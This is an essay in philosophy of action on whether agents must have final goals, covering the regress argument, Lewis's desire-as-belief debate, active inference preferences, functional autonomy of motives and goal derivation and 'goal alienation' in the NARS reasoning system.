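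Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe answer that someone in a loop could get everything he desires and still get nothing he really wants, since he wants none of it for its own sake. Vranas replies that the person might also want some member of the loop for itself. That is a good defense of his reading of Aristotle, who needs an end that we don't pursue for the sake of any other. But it doesn't help someone who denies that there are any final goals, because a goal wanted for itself is final even if it is also instrumental. To resist Broadie and Rowe, the denier has to say that Dan really does want the job and the car, even though he wants neither for itself. This isn't obviously absurd, and the phrase "really wants" doesn't settle whether it is true.

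### Different chains can have different ends

Even if every chain ends in something the agent wants for itself, the chains need not all end in the same thing, just as everyone has a mother but not the same one. Ines saves so that she can see her friend, and she may also practise scales so that she can sing well, without having one goal that both activities serve. John Ackrill, Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach all thought Aristotle had overlooked this. They took him to argue that because every purposeful activity aims at some end that we desire for itself, there must be one end at which every such activity aims.

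Vranas, developing Wedin's interpretation, argues that Aristotle never makes this inference. On his reading, Aristotle has two separate premises. One is that there is a universal end, because of which we pursue every end. The other is that there is a non-instrumental end, which we don't pursue because of any other. Together they imply that exactly one end is universal and that it is also the only non-instrumental end. To see why, let *a* be a universal end. We pursue every other end because of *a*, so no other end is non-instrumental. By the second premise, some end is non-instrumental, so it must be *a*. If there were another universal end, *b*, we would pursue *a* because of *b*, which would make *a* instrumental.

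This proof is valid, but one of its premises is that there is a universal end, and the regress argument supports only the other premise. Aristotle supports the universal end separately, by observing that bridle-making serves horsemanship and horsemanship serves generalship, and by placing political science above all such pursuits. Anyone who doubts that a person's whole life forms a single hierarchy of this kind can accept the regress argument and still think people have several unrelated final goals.

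People could have several final goals even if Aristotle were right about the universal end, since he thinks we choose honour, pleasure and understanding for themselves as well as for the sake of happiness.

### A model of how means get their value

None of these philosophers uses the following model, which is only an illustration, but it makes clear what the regress argument has to assume. Let the value of a goal be how much an agent wants it, whether for itself or for what it leads to. Then

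v_i = b_i + Σ_j a_ij × v_j

Here v_i is the value of goal i. Its underived value, b_i, is how much the agent wants it apart from any other goal, and a_ij is the probability she assigns to reaching goal j as a result of reaching goal i. The sum runs over all the goals that i serves. If v is the list of values, b the list of underived values and A the table of probabilities, the equations for all her goals can be written together as v = b + Av. For simplicity, we ignore any drawbacks of the means and assume that the agent can't reach an end without the means to it.

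In this model, means get their value from ends, and having a goal adds no value by itself. Stephen White considers a similar principle about reasons in *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020), on which an agent's reasons to pursue the means come from the considerations that favour adopting the end.

Suppose Ines gives seeing her friend an underived value of 10, and wants to fly and to save only so that she can see her. If she thinks the flight is 90% likely to lead to the meeting, the flight is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she thinks saving gives her a 50% chance of taking the flight, saving is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. As with utilities, adding these numbers would count the same want more than once.

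If the two friends fall out and the meeting becomes worth nothing to Ines, the flight is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, and saving is worth nothing either. Hume makes the same point when he writes that if we were indifferent to an end, we would be equally indifferent to the means. A finite chain of means has no value unless something in it has underived value.

Loops are less simple, because they have no last goal from which to start the calculation. Suppose Dan wants his car only to get to work and his job only to pay for the car, and he thinks each is 90% likely to do so. If the job were worth 10 to him, the car would be worth 9, and the job would then be worth 8.1, which contradicts the starting value of 10. The same thing happens with any other starting value except 0, so neither the job nor the car can be worth anything to him.

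This result holds for any finite number of goals, however they are connected, if support weakens at each link. More exactly, when one goal can serve several others, the probabilities of reaching the goals it serves must add up to less than 1, and this must be true of every goal. If no goal has underived value, the goal whose value is furthest from zero gets all its value from the goals it serves. None of those goals has a value further from zero, and the probabilities add up to less than 1, so its value would have to be closer to zero than it is. This is impossible unless its value is zero, in which case every other goal's value is zero too.

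The exception is a loop in which support doesn't weaken. If Dan is certain that the car will get him to work and that the job will pay for the car, the equations require only that the two have the same value, which could be 7, 7,000 or zero. This corresponds to the loop that Vranas's reading of Aristotle allows, in which each end is exactly as choiceworthy as the other. In more complicated loops, goals can have nonzero value even without certainty. If three goals each have a 50% chance of leading to each of the other two, they can have any value that is the same for all three. But the probabilities have to balance exactly. If they were all 49% or all 51%, the only consistent value would again be zero.

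The table shows what happens to two goals that support each other equally.

| Underived value of each goal | Probability on each link | Resulting value of each goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Any amount, the same for both |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | No consistent value |

A defender of loops could say that Dan is certain enough, and that the job and the car are in fact worth 7 to him. But neither his beliefs nor the way the two goals support each other explains why they are worth 7 and not 0. The difference would affect his behaviour. If someone offered him something worth 5 in exchange for both the job and the car, he would refuse if they were worth 7 to him and accept if they were worth 0. If he refuses, it is natural to say that he wants this way of life, with the job and the car together, for its own sake. The defender may be right that he still doesn't want either part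 for itself, but Dan then seems to have a final goal that consists of both, so the exception is not much use to someone who thinks that nobody has final goals.

In an endless chain, every goal could get all of its value from the one after it. If each goal has a 50% chance of leading to the next, for example, the goals could be worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. But this requires that there be no limit to how much the agent can want something. If she can't value anything at more than 1,000, the first goal is worth at most 500, because it has only a 50% chance of leading to the second. Applying the same limit to the third goal means the first is worth at most 250, and continuing along the chain lowers its value to nothing.

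### Goals that support one another

Coherentists about ends think that goals can support one another without resting on a foundation. They often take John Dewey as a model because he rejected the idea of a fixed end at which action stops. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he observes that a sailor who reaches harbour goes on to do something else, so the port is the beginning of one activity as much as the end of another. Dewey calls ends "redirecting pivots" and says that new ones keep appearing as our activities have new consequences.

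But a sailor who will want something new after every landing need not want this landing for the sake of whatever comes next. Dewey also says that people shot and threw things before they had targets, and set up targets to make shooting more effective and interesting. Shooting is then a means to hitting the target, and having a target to aim at is a means to more interesting shooting. Having a target and hitting it are different states of affairs, so this isn't a loop in which the shooting and the target are each for the sake of the other.

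Dewey thought that people want some things at least partly for their own sake. His account of where goals come from starts with something like underived value, when people stumble on a consequence, find that they like it and then begin to aim at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes his view that a newborn baby first cries from hunger without any end in view, learns that crying brings food and only then cries in order to get it. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, he holds that pupils should at some point enjoy every subject, including arithmetic, for its own sake.

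In *Reflective sovereignty*, Richardson (1994) thinks Dewey exaggerated what follows from our ability to revise any of our commitments. He argues that we can still organise our ends into a system even if every part of it is open to revision. In *Practical coherence*, another chapter of the same book, he denies that our norms are or should be "pyramidally arrayed", with all their warrant coming from a few self-evident starting points at the top. If such starting points exist, they are probably specific and scattered among our commitments, and we gather their support by connecting the commitments with one another.

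The model allows for much of this. Suppose Dan comes to like his job and his car a little, so that a month of either has an underived value of 1 for him, while each still has a 90% chance of leading to another month of the other. The table then gives each a value of 10, which is the sum of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on. Nothing is counted twice, because every step round the loop brings a further month that he would enjoy. Nine-tenths of the job's value to him is therefore derived, and the same is true of the car. Neither is the foundation of the other. If he stopped liking the car for itself, the job would still be worth about 5.3 to him and the car about 4.7. The values would fall to zero only if he stopped liking both.

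So the regress argument doesn't require one supreme goal, or even a clear division between goals that give support and goals that receive it. A person's underived wants may be small and scattered, and the connections among them may account for most of what she cares about. But in the model, those connections can't account for all of it, outside the exceptional cases.

It is also no use for a loop in which support is complete and the goals have underived value too. If the job is worth 1 more than the car and the car is worth exactly as much as the job, the equations have no solution. Dan can look forward to an unlimited number of pleasant months, and their total value is not finite. This familiar difficulty with adding up an endless future doesn't count against the possibility of such a life.

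A coherentist could also reject the assumption that support between goals only passes value on. Perhaps gardening and cooking each become more appealing to someone who does both, and not because either is a means to the other. The model could represent this by letting the underived value of each depend on whether the other is present. But then the person wants to garden for its own sake, provided she also cooks. Coherence would help explain why she has this final goal without making it instrumental.

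Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate wanting a goal from being justified in having it. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, describes a circle in which every goal is justified. People start with a biological urge to survive. Finding things to live for strengthens their will to live and so helps them survive, and they then need to survive to pursue those things. Schmidtz presents this circle as an alternative to Bernard Williams's claim that there must be at least one reason that "holds itself up". But the things people live for are final goals, which they pursue for their own sake even if they had a further reason to adopt them. If Schmidtz is right, people can justify all their final goals, but he assumes that they have some.

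*Rational Desire and Organic Holism of Justification* (Amit 2018) also defends a coherentist view of justification, on which other valuable ends justify each end a person values. Amit distinguishes valuing an end from merely desiring it, as when a smoker desires cigarettes without valuing them. A coherentist theory of justification can leave the smoker's desire unjustified, but he still has it, and it may not depend on any of his other goals.

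### What the argument proves if it succeeds

The model describes an agent who wants each means exactly as much as her ends and beliefs warrant. Real people adjust more slowly, and someone could in principle go on for years with a set of goals that all once served something she no longer cares about. The regress argument allows for this, because it applies only to a person whose instrumental goals are up to date, who has a limited number of goals and who isn't in one of the exceptional loops. Such a person must want something for its own sake if she wants anything at all.

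The argument doesn't identify the final goal. It might be something early in the chain that the person enjoys, as Ines may enjoy flying, rather than the last thing she would mention if asked.

The regress argument also does not show that the final goal is justified. Davidson's example of a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint describes a goal that could end a chain as well as the love of children could. Hume's conclusion that reason can never account for our ultimate ends goes further than the regress argument, which leaves open that there are good reasons for some final goals and none for others. Korsgaard's argument from the things people choose back to the value of rational nature is a different regress, about what makes a goal good.

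The final goal need not be permanent or shared. The equations describe one agent at one time, so they don't constrain what she will want later or what anyone else wants.

In the model, "underived" means only that the value doesn't come from other goals. The value could still depend on the agent's beliefs about what is good. If somebody persuaded Ines that friendship wasn't good in itself, the underived value of the visit might fall from 10 to 0, even though she would be as sure as before that the flight would get her to Lisbon.

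## Whether goals can be derived from beliefs about what is good

Some philosophers think that every final goal rests on a belief that something is good. Ines, for example, may want to see her friend because she believes friendship is good. The opposing view, which goes back to Hume, is that a belief can't give anyone a new goal unless she already wants something.

### The guise of the good

The "guise of the good" is the doctrine that people want only what they see as good in some way. Velleman complains in *The Guise of the Good* that this doctrine turns the agent into "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he thinks the act or its consequences desirable.

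Warren Quinn gave one of the best-known arguments for the doctrine of the guise of the good. He imagined a man who is simply disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he isn't afraid of silence. Quinn thought this disposition gives the man no reason to turn radios on, and many readers doubt that he wants to do it in any ordinary sense. Defenders of the doctrine say he sees nothing good in doing it, and that we would understand him at once if he did.

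*The Guise of the Objectively Good* (2013) lists apparent counterexamples such as Milton's Satan, who takes evil as his good, and Augustine, who says he stole pears for the sake of the wrong itself. Defenders usually reply that such people do see something good in what they pursue. Satan may think evil is his only way to liberty and glory. Davidson's man who longs to drink a can of paint is harder to explain this way, because he never thinks doing so would be a good idea.

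The doctrine is more plausible if "good" means good in some respect. In Plato's story, Leontius is ashamed of wanting to look at corpses but looks anyway. He may think the pleasure is good in one respect, but he doesn't think he is justified in seeking it. *The Guise of the Objectively Good* argues against the stronger claim that people always believe they have sufficient reason for their ends. Suppose a doctor who wants to get home doesn't ask about allergies and prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. The patient's friend, who knows nothing about medicine, carefully gives her the drug. We blame the doctor, but not the friend, for being ignorant of the allergy, partly because the doctor knew he should have asked. If he had thought his haste was fully justified, it would be hard to explain why we blame only him.

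The weaker doctrine is consistent with the case of Leontius, but it explains less. Nearly everything is good in some respect, so judging that something is good in some respect can't by itself explain why someone wants it and not something else.

### Nagel's motivated desires

Thomas Nagel defended the role of belief differently in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He accepted that whenever someone deliberately pursues a goal, we can say she wants it. But he distinguished unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which come over people, from motivated desires, which people arrive at for reasons. For example, a hungry man who finds his fridge empty comes to want to go shopping, and his hunger and his discovery explain the new desire.

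That desire is instrumental, but Nagel thought that reasons could also explain desires without an earlier desire. Suppose Ines learns that she will have a bad toothache next month unless she sees a dentist now. She is in no pain today, but she makes an appointment because she recognises that her future pain gives her a reason to act. We can say that she wants to avoid the pain, but for Nagel we say so because the reason moved her, and the desire does not help explain how it could.

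Nagel compared this with logic. Someone who believes that the streets are wet if it has rained, and that it has rained, concludes that the streets are wet. She presumably believes that this form of argument is valid, but she doesn't need that belief as a third premise. Similarly, he thought, a desire can be present whenever someone acts for a reason, yet not be part of what moves her.

If Nagel is right, a goal can be final and still derived from a belief. Ines may want to be free of pain next month for its own sake, yet have this goal only because she believes she has reason to care about her future. T. M. Scanlon goes further and identifies the desires that move people with judgements about what they have reason to do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

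### Hume's claim that belief alone moves no one

In the *Treatise*, Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, turns this into the claims that every action requires a desire and no other mental state except a belief about means, and that reasoning can change what someone desires only if it starts from a desire. A follower of Hume would therefore say that Ines already wanted her future to go well. People have this desire almost all the time, so it is easy to overlook.

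Nagel's cases can't settle the matter alone, because a Humean can always add a general background desire. Lewis (1999) does this in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, with a case that his opponents might use against him. A philosophy department must hire either Neiss, an affable old friend of yours, or Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered, so you seem to have acted on a belief and against your desires.

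Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others are cold. You would enjoy having Neiss as a colleague. Your desire to hire the best candidate involves no such feeling, but it can move you too. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* discusses a similar objection, that people who don't want to get out of bed still get up, and warns against drawing conclusions about desire from how people talk.

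The cold desire protects Hume's view but makes it harder to see what Humeans and their opponents disagree about. If the desire to hire the best candidate has no feeling of its own and appears whenever you believe that someone is the best candidate, an opponent can ask how it differs from the belief. Humeans can answer that people sometimes believe something is good without desiring it. Someone who is depressed may believe that seeing her friends would be good and still have no wish to see them. The opponent can reply that the belief would move her if she were fully rational. The question is then whether a rational agent's desires could always match her beliefs about what is good. Lewis tried to prove that they couldn't.

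### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Let A be some state of affairs, such as the town building a new tram line, and let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that A is good. V(A) is how much an agent wants A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is how probable she thinks something is. The desire-as-belief thesis is that, for every rational agent and every A,

V(A) = P(A°)

If Ines is 70% sure that the tram would be good, she should want it to degree 0.7. Lewis ignores degrees of goodness to keep the argument simple, and he doesn't assume any theory of what makes things good.

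He combines the thesis with the formula for expected utility, applied to any state of affairs and not only to actions:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w)

Here each outcome, w, is a complete way the world might be. Only outcomes in which A is true contribute to V(A), since the others have zero probability given A. Let A be the proposition that the town will build the tram. If Ines learns A, she rules out the outcomes in which the town doesn't build it, but the relative probabilities of the rest stay the same, so her V(A) does too. The assumption that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged is called invariance.

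Now suppose that Ines's desires match her beliefs both before and after she learns A. Beforehand, V(A) equals P(A°). Afterwards, it equals her new probability that the tram is good, which is P(A° | A). Since V(A) hasn't changed, it follows that

P(A° | A) = P(A°)

So A and A° have to be probabilistically independent. Learning that the town will build the tram must not change how likely Ines thinks it is that the tram would be good. This requirement is already strange, because the town council may know more about trams than she does. But Lewis's main point is that even if A and A° start out independent, a rational agent can learn something that makes them dependent.

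Suppose Ines gives a probability of 0.5 to the town building the tram and 0.5 to the tram being good, and treats the two as independent. A friend who follows local politics then tells her that the town council cancels only good projects. If Ines believes her, she can conclude that the town will build the tram, that the tram would be good, or both. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017) illustrates this step of the argument with a diagram, and the table illustrates it with numbers.

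| | Before | After learning that A or A° is true |
|---|---|---|
| The town builds the tram, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town builds the tram, and it isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town doesn't build it, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town doesn't build it, and it wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability that the tram is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability that it is good, given that the town builds it | 1/2 | 1/2 |

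The friend's remark rules out only the fourth possibility. The probability that the tram is good rises to 2/3, but it is still 1/2 given that the town builds the tram. If Ines's desire matches her belief at this point, she wants the tram to degree 2/3. Suppose she then learns that the town will build it. Her probability that it is good falls to 1/2, while by invariance her desire stays at 2/3. The thesis is therefore false either before or after she learns this.

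The same thing happens with other numbers, as long as all four possibilities start with some probability. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that weakening the thesis doesn't help much, because even if desires only had to be close to beliefs about goodness, or proportional to them, new information could still make the two differ widely. Lewis concluded that we should give up the thesis, since the alternative was to give up the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence.

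Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, doubts one step of the argument. Even if people should revise their beliefs by this rule, it isn't obvious that they could learn every proposition on its own. Ines might be unable to learn only that A or A° is true without also changing her mind about what is good. Her friend's remark might change her view of the council, and so of every project it approves.

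### Replies to Lewis

Price replied in 1989 that a desire for A should match the probability that A is good given that A is true:

V(A) = P(A° | A)

He therefore rejects the assumption that the relevant belief is unconditional. In the example, this conditional probability is 1/2 at the start and remains 1/2 after the friend's remark and after Ines learns that the town will build the tram. Her desire never has to change, so the contradiction disappears. The proposal is also natural, since someone deciding whether to want a tram should ask how good things would be with it.

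Lewis answered in 1996, and Campbell reconstructs his answer. He argued that Price's equation amounts to

V(A) = P(G | A)

where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. All rational agents would then want things to the extent that those things make G likely, and two agents with the same beliefs would have the same desires. Lewis did not try to refute this view. He said only that it was "not the right form of anti-Humeanism", because he was looking for a view on which agents with the same information could still value different things.

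If we put G itself in place of A in the equation, we get V(G) = P(G | G) = 1, whatever the agent believes. Evidence can therefore change how much she wants a tram or a friend, but not how much she wants something good to happen. A philosopher who accepts Price's reply, as Lewis understood it, derives every goal except this one from beliefs, and this one has the same role as a basic desire in Hume's theory.

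Campbell thinks that different agents could have different versions of this proposition. Each agent would still have one desire that her beliefs couldn't change, but it need not be the same desire in everyone. He argues that if desire as belief is true, the probability of A°, the proposition that A is good, must always equal the probability that a good state of affairs obtains given A. A° was then never logically independent of A, and Lewis begged the question by treating it as independent. This conflicts with Lewis's 1976 argument that no proposition could have a probability that always matched a conditional probability in this way. Campbell replies that the 1976 result is controversial and that relying on it would be a different argument anyway.

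Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, reject Lewis's formula for V, the degree to which someone wants A. The formula measures V by how good things are likely to be if A turns out to be true, so it treats a desirable state of affairs as good news. A causal version of decision theory instead measures V by how good things would be if the agent brought A about.

Suppose a patient hopes for a clean result on a medical test. A clean result always indicates good health, she thinks she is 50% likely to be healthy, and health is worth 1 to her and illness 0. As news, a clean result is worth 1 both before and after she gets it. But making the result clean wouldn't make her healthier, so on the causal measure a clean result is worth only 0.5 beforehand. Once she learns the result is clean, she is sure she is healthy, and its value on the causal measure rises to 1.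 Invariance therefore fails on the causal measure, so Lewis can no longer derive independence.

Lewis used causal decision theory to explain what people should choose, but he thought the older formula described what they want. Byrne and Hájek think it odd to separate the two. Williams doubts that the change helps, because the two measures agree for an agent who already knows exactly how everything else depends on A, and a version of Lewis's argument works again for that agent. He finds one formulation of causal decision theory that blocks the argument, but objects to it for other reasons.

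Byrne and Hájek also suggest that Lewis's proof might apply only to extremely idealised agents, or that decision theory may be unable to express what Hume's opponents believe. The last suggestion has some force, because Lewis's argument doesn't rule out that Ines's wish to see her friend could depend on her belief that friendship is good, even if the strength of the wish doesn't always equal the probability she gives the belief.

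Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, rejects the assumption that there has to be a single belief, that A is good, whose probability matches the desire. People should want things to the extent of their expected goodness:

V(A) = Σ g × P(the world is good to degree g | A)

Suppose Ines thinks that with the tram the world has a 30% chance of being good to degree 10 and a 70% chance of being good to degree 4. She should then want the tram to degree 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. This equation follows from decision theory, so Lewis's result doesn't threaten it. Williams notes that the equation connects desire only with judgements about complete outcomes, whereas we might have hoped to explain how someone is moved by the belief that giving this money to charity is good.

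Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents can both accept the equation between desires and expectations of goodness. They disagree about what makes one possible world better than another. A Humean thinks this ultimately depends on what people desire, and an opponent thinks it doesn't. The equation doesn't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't specify whether desires or expectations of goodness are more basic.

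Degrees of goodness also matter for another reason. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat and are about to drown. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and equally certain about Bob. Your desire that both be saved is about twice as strong as your desire that just one be saved. If your desire that Ann be saved has strength 0.95, your desire that both be saved should be about 1.9, but no probability is greater than 1. To satisfy the original thesis, you would have to be less sure that it is good to save Ann than that a fair coin will land heads. With six friends drowning, you could be no surer that it would be good to save any one of them than that a die will land on six.

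This seems to me the most damaging objection to the original thesis, because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about learning. Desire has to respond both to the probability that something is good and to how good it would be, which are different quantities.

Bradley and Stefánsson also reject invariance, but on different grounds from Byrne and Hájek. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the desirability of A measures how welcome the news of A would be. If you are already almost certain that you will survive the day, learning that you will is hardly news. So as A becomes more certain, its desirability approaches a neutral point. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire only what they don't yet have. Once the town has agreed to build the tram, the number that measures Ines's desire for it changes,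 but she can still rank the possible worlds exactly as before, so she need not think less of the tram.

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but reject the assumption that A° is the same proposition throughout. If "good" is partly a matter of the agent's own state of mind, the content of her belief that the tram is good may change as she learns things, and her desire can change with it. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. For almost any strength of desire, we can find some proposition with the same probability, but that match does not make the proposition a claim about goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that several serious theories of ethics do make goodness depend partly on the agent's state of mind.

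Their reply protects the equation but may not help someone who wants to derive goals from beliefs. If the tram counts as good for Ines because she wants it, her belief that it is good reflects her desire and can't be its source. To explain the desire, the belief would have to depend on something else about her, such as her views about what she has reason to do.

### Animals, and desire as an appearance of goodness

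All these equations concern agents who have beliefs about what is good. Rats want to get away from cats and to be near other rats, yet it is doubtful that rats have any concept of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a puzzle for theories that connect desire with goodness. If rats can want things without judging them good, we need a reason to think that people can't.

One answer is that adult humans, unlike rats, can ask whether what they want is worth wanting, and perhaps some of their goals come from the answers. But then belief explains only some human goals. Thirst and fear of heights look more like the rat's goals, and people have them before they can judge anything.

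Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie propose instead that to desire something is for it to appear good. This differs from believing that it is good, because a cigarette can look good to a smoker who believes it isn't, just as a straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. Stampe observes that a patient can consistently say that an operation is good though it doesn't seem good to him. But he thinks that nobody can consistently claim to want something that doesn't seem good to them at all.

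This theory avoids Lewis's argument, because an appearance is not a belief and need not follow the rules for revising beliefs. It also weakens the objection from animals, since animals perceive many things they have no opinions about. It doesn't remove that objection entirely, because Stampe and Oddie have in mind a sophisticated kind of perception, like seeing that a face looks like Mikhail Gorbachev's. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that rats can represent goodness even in this way. Saying that food appears good to a hungry rat simply because it attracts the rat would only redescribe the rat's desire.

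Accepting the theory also means giving up the claim that final goals rest on judgements, because if wanting the cigarette consists in its appearing good, the appearance is not a separate state that produces the desire.

### Preferences as prior probabilities in active inference

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, connects goals with beliefs that are something like expectations that an outcome will happen, rather than beliefs that it is good. The theory describes perception and action as two ways for an organism to make its model of the world and its sensations agree. If I expect to see a cup but see a bowl, I can revise the expectation, and if I expect my arm to be raised but it isn't, I can raise it.

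To model decisions, researchers give the agent a prior probability distribution over outcomes, meaning one that it has before it considers any particular action. An outcome has a high prior probability if the agent prefers it. The agent then chooses the policy π for which the following sum is greatest:

Σ Q(o | π) × ln P*(o) + expected information gain

Q(o | π) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome o if it follows policy π, and P*(o) is the prior that represents its preferences. The second term is larger for policies that would let the agent learn more about the world. Researchers usually write the sum with its sign reversed, call it expected free energy and say that the agent minimises it.

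Suppose Ines's preference prior assigns a probability of 0.9 to seeing her friend and 0.1 to missing her. The natural logarithms are about −0.11 and −2.30. If she has a 90% chance of seeing her friend by flying and no chance by staying at home, flying scores 0.9 × (−0.11) + 0.1 × (−2.30), or about −0.33, and staying scores −2.30. Flying scores higher, so she flies if neither policy would teach her anything.

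Apart from the information term, this is an expected utility calculation in which the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its prior probability. We can also go in the other direction. Given any list of utilities for a finite number of outcomes, we can define

P*(o) = exp(U(o)) / Σ exp(U(o′))

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. If seeing the friend has a utility of 10 and missing her has 0, the preference prior must favour seeing her by about 22,000 to 1. The resulting model ranks policies exactly as the utilities did, except that it also values information.

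This way of writing preferences led Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel to question, in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), whether a theory of adaptive behaviour needs rewards at all. The philosopher Andy Clark calls the resulting picture of the mind a "desert landscape", in which expectations replace rewards and perhaps even desires.

But the two probabilities in the formula behave differently. If the airline cancels three flights in a row, Ines should lower Q, her estimate of how likely she is to see her friend by flying. Her preference prior stays at 0.9 because she doesn't treat the cancelled flights as evidence against it. She looks for another way to make the world match it. By the direction-of-fit test, the prior is a desire, even though it has the mathematical form of a belief.

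Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer defend a similar conclusion in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022). They distinguish models of movement from models of decision. When someone raises an arm, an expectation about the arm's position may control the muscles, but we need not call that expectation a desire. They argue that in models of decision, however, we can identify terms that represent what the agent wants and how strongly.

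The dispute is clearest in the dark room problem. If organisms only try to avoid surprises, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and his colleagues answer that animals like us don't expect to spend our lives in dark rooms without food, so staying there would soon become very surprising. Colin Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), argues that the problem is still serious for purely predictive accounts of motivation. An animal that has gone hungry for weeks has plenty of evidence that it will be hungry tomorrow. A purely predictive account can explain why it keeps looking for food only if the animal still expects to be fed despite this evidence, and that expectation plays the same role as wanting to eat.

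In some models, the agent learns its preference priors from experience and comes to seek the outcomes it has often encountered. These priors respond to evidence about what usually happens, as ordinary beliefs do. If all of them were learned this way, an animal that was often hungry would come to prefer hunger. A modeller can prevent this by fixing some priors at the start, such as the expectation of being fed, but then the agent has not derived those preferences from anything it has learned.

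## How a means can become an end

People sometimes keep a goal they adopted as a means after it stops being useful. Suppose Ines starts a Portuguese class so that she can talk to her friend's family in Lisbon. Two years later she and her friend have fallen out, but she still goes to class every Tuesday and would be upset if the school closed. Under the regress argument's model, the class should have become worthless to her when the friendship ended, unless by then she had come to value it for its own sake.

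The best-known name for this kind of change, "functional autonomy", comes from Gordon Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). Allport, an American psychologist, objected to theories that traced every adult motive back to a few instincts or childhood drives. One of his examples is a former sailor who longs for the sea. The man may have become a sailor to earn a living, but he now earns his living on land and still wants to go back. Allport compared such a motive to a tree that grew from a seed but no longer depends on it. The sailor's goal is historically derived from his need for money, but he no longer holds it for that reason.

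Allport also cited rats that kept scratching their ears after an irritant applied by an experimenter had gone. The rats probably did not want to scratch in the way that the sailor wants the sea. In a 1961 book, Allport himself treated repetitive behaviour and addictions as a different kind of functional autonomy from the interests and values that people regard as their own.

The theory doesn't specify which means will become ends or how the change happens. Long use doesn't always turn a means into an end. For example, few people who caught the same bus to work for thirty years miss it when they retire.

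### Derived goals in NARS

The computer scientist Pei Wang built a similar process into the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a program designed to reason about any subject using limited knowledge, memory and time. A goal in NARS is a statement that the program tries to make true. In *The self-organization of goals*, Wang calls a goal original if someone gives it to the program and derivative if the program produces it from another goal. Original goals are usually too complex to achieve in one step. If the program has the goal C and believes that A leads to C, it can derive the goal A.

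Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, sets out the logic of this step. Each belief has two numbers. Its frequency, f, is the proportion of the evidence that supports it, and its confidence is c = w / (w + k), where w is the amount of evidence and k is a constant, usually 1. A goal has a desire-value, which is a pair of numbers of the same kind. It measures how far the event would bring about the program's overall desired state, a term that just summarises its current goals. If the belief that A leads to C has the values f₁ and c₁, and the goal C has the values f₂ and c₂, then Xu proposes that the goal A should have

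f = f₁ × f₂ and c = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂

Suppose a user wants a warehouse robot to deliver a parcel, and this goal has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. The robot's belief that clearing an aisle leads to delivery has a frequency and a confidence of 0.9 each. The derived goal of clearing the aisle then has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

NARS doesn't act on a derived goal immediately, because the same action might ruin a more important goal. It first adds the new goal to its evidence about whether a clear aisle is desirable. One version of the program then works out an overall desirability,

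d = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5

and pursues the goal only if d is above a threshold. Here d is about 0.79. If the threshold is 0.8, the robot leaves the aisle alone. Now suppose that a second parcel leads it to derive the same goal again, and that it treats this as separate evidence. The confidence rises to about 0.84, and so does d, and the robot starts clearing the aisle.

If both customers then cancel their orders, a conventional program would stop clearing the aisle, because that routine would run only as part of the routine for delivering parcels. But NARS doesn't permanently keep the link between a derived goal and its parent. It has stored the desirability of a clear aisle as two numbers, and cancelling the deliveries doesn't automatically change them. The robot may keep clearing the aisle until more urgent goals displace that goal or it finds evidence against that goal.

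Wang calls this "goal alienation" and describes functional autonomy as the start of it. An alienated goal has become an end, and achieving it may not help the agent reach the original goal, or may even prevent that. For example, the robot could block the loading bay with the boxes it moves out of the aisle.

A goal can also be badly derived before any link is lost. Xu imagines a system that has learned that pressing a button when a light is on leads to pain 70% of the time, but pressing it in general is followed by no pain 90% of the time. Programmers have often represented "avoid pain" as the goal "no pain". Pressing the button then looks like a means to this goal, although not pressing it would be at least as safe. The system may press the button even when the light is on, because 90% is greater than 70%. Xu's solution is to give the system "anti-goals", events to avoid, so that it doesn't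 adopt an action merely because no pain usually follows. If a system without anti-goals derived the goal of pressing the button and then lost track of where that goal came from, it would have an alienated goal that had never served any purpose.

Wang's main reason for not keeping the links is that storing them all and checking them whenever the program works on a goal would take too much memory and time. He also thinks it can be useful to keep pursuing a goal after its parent has gone, since other goals may need it or the parent may return. For example, a clear aisle will make the next parcel easier to deliver. Because its knowledge is limited, the program can't reliably tell from the parent's state alone whether the derived goal is still worth pursuing.

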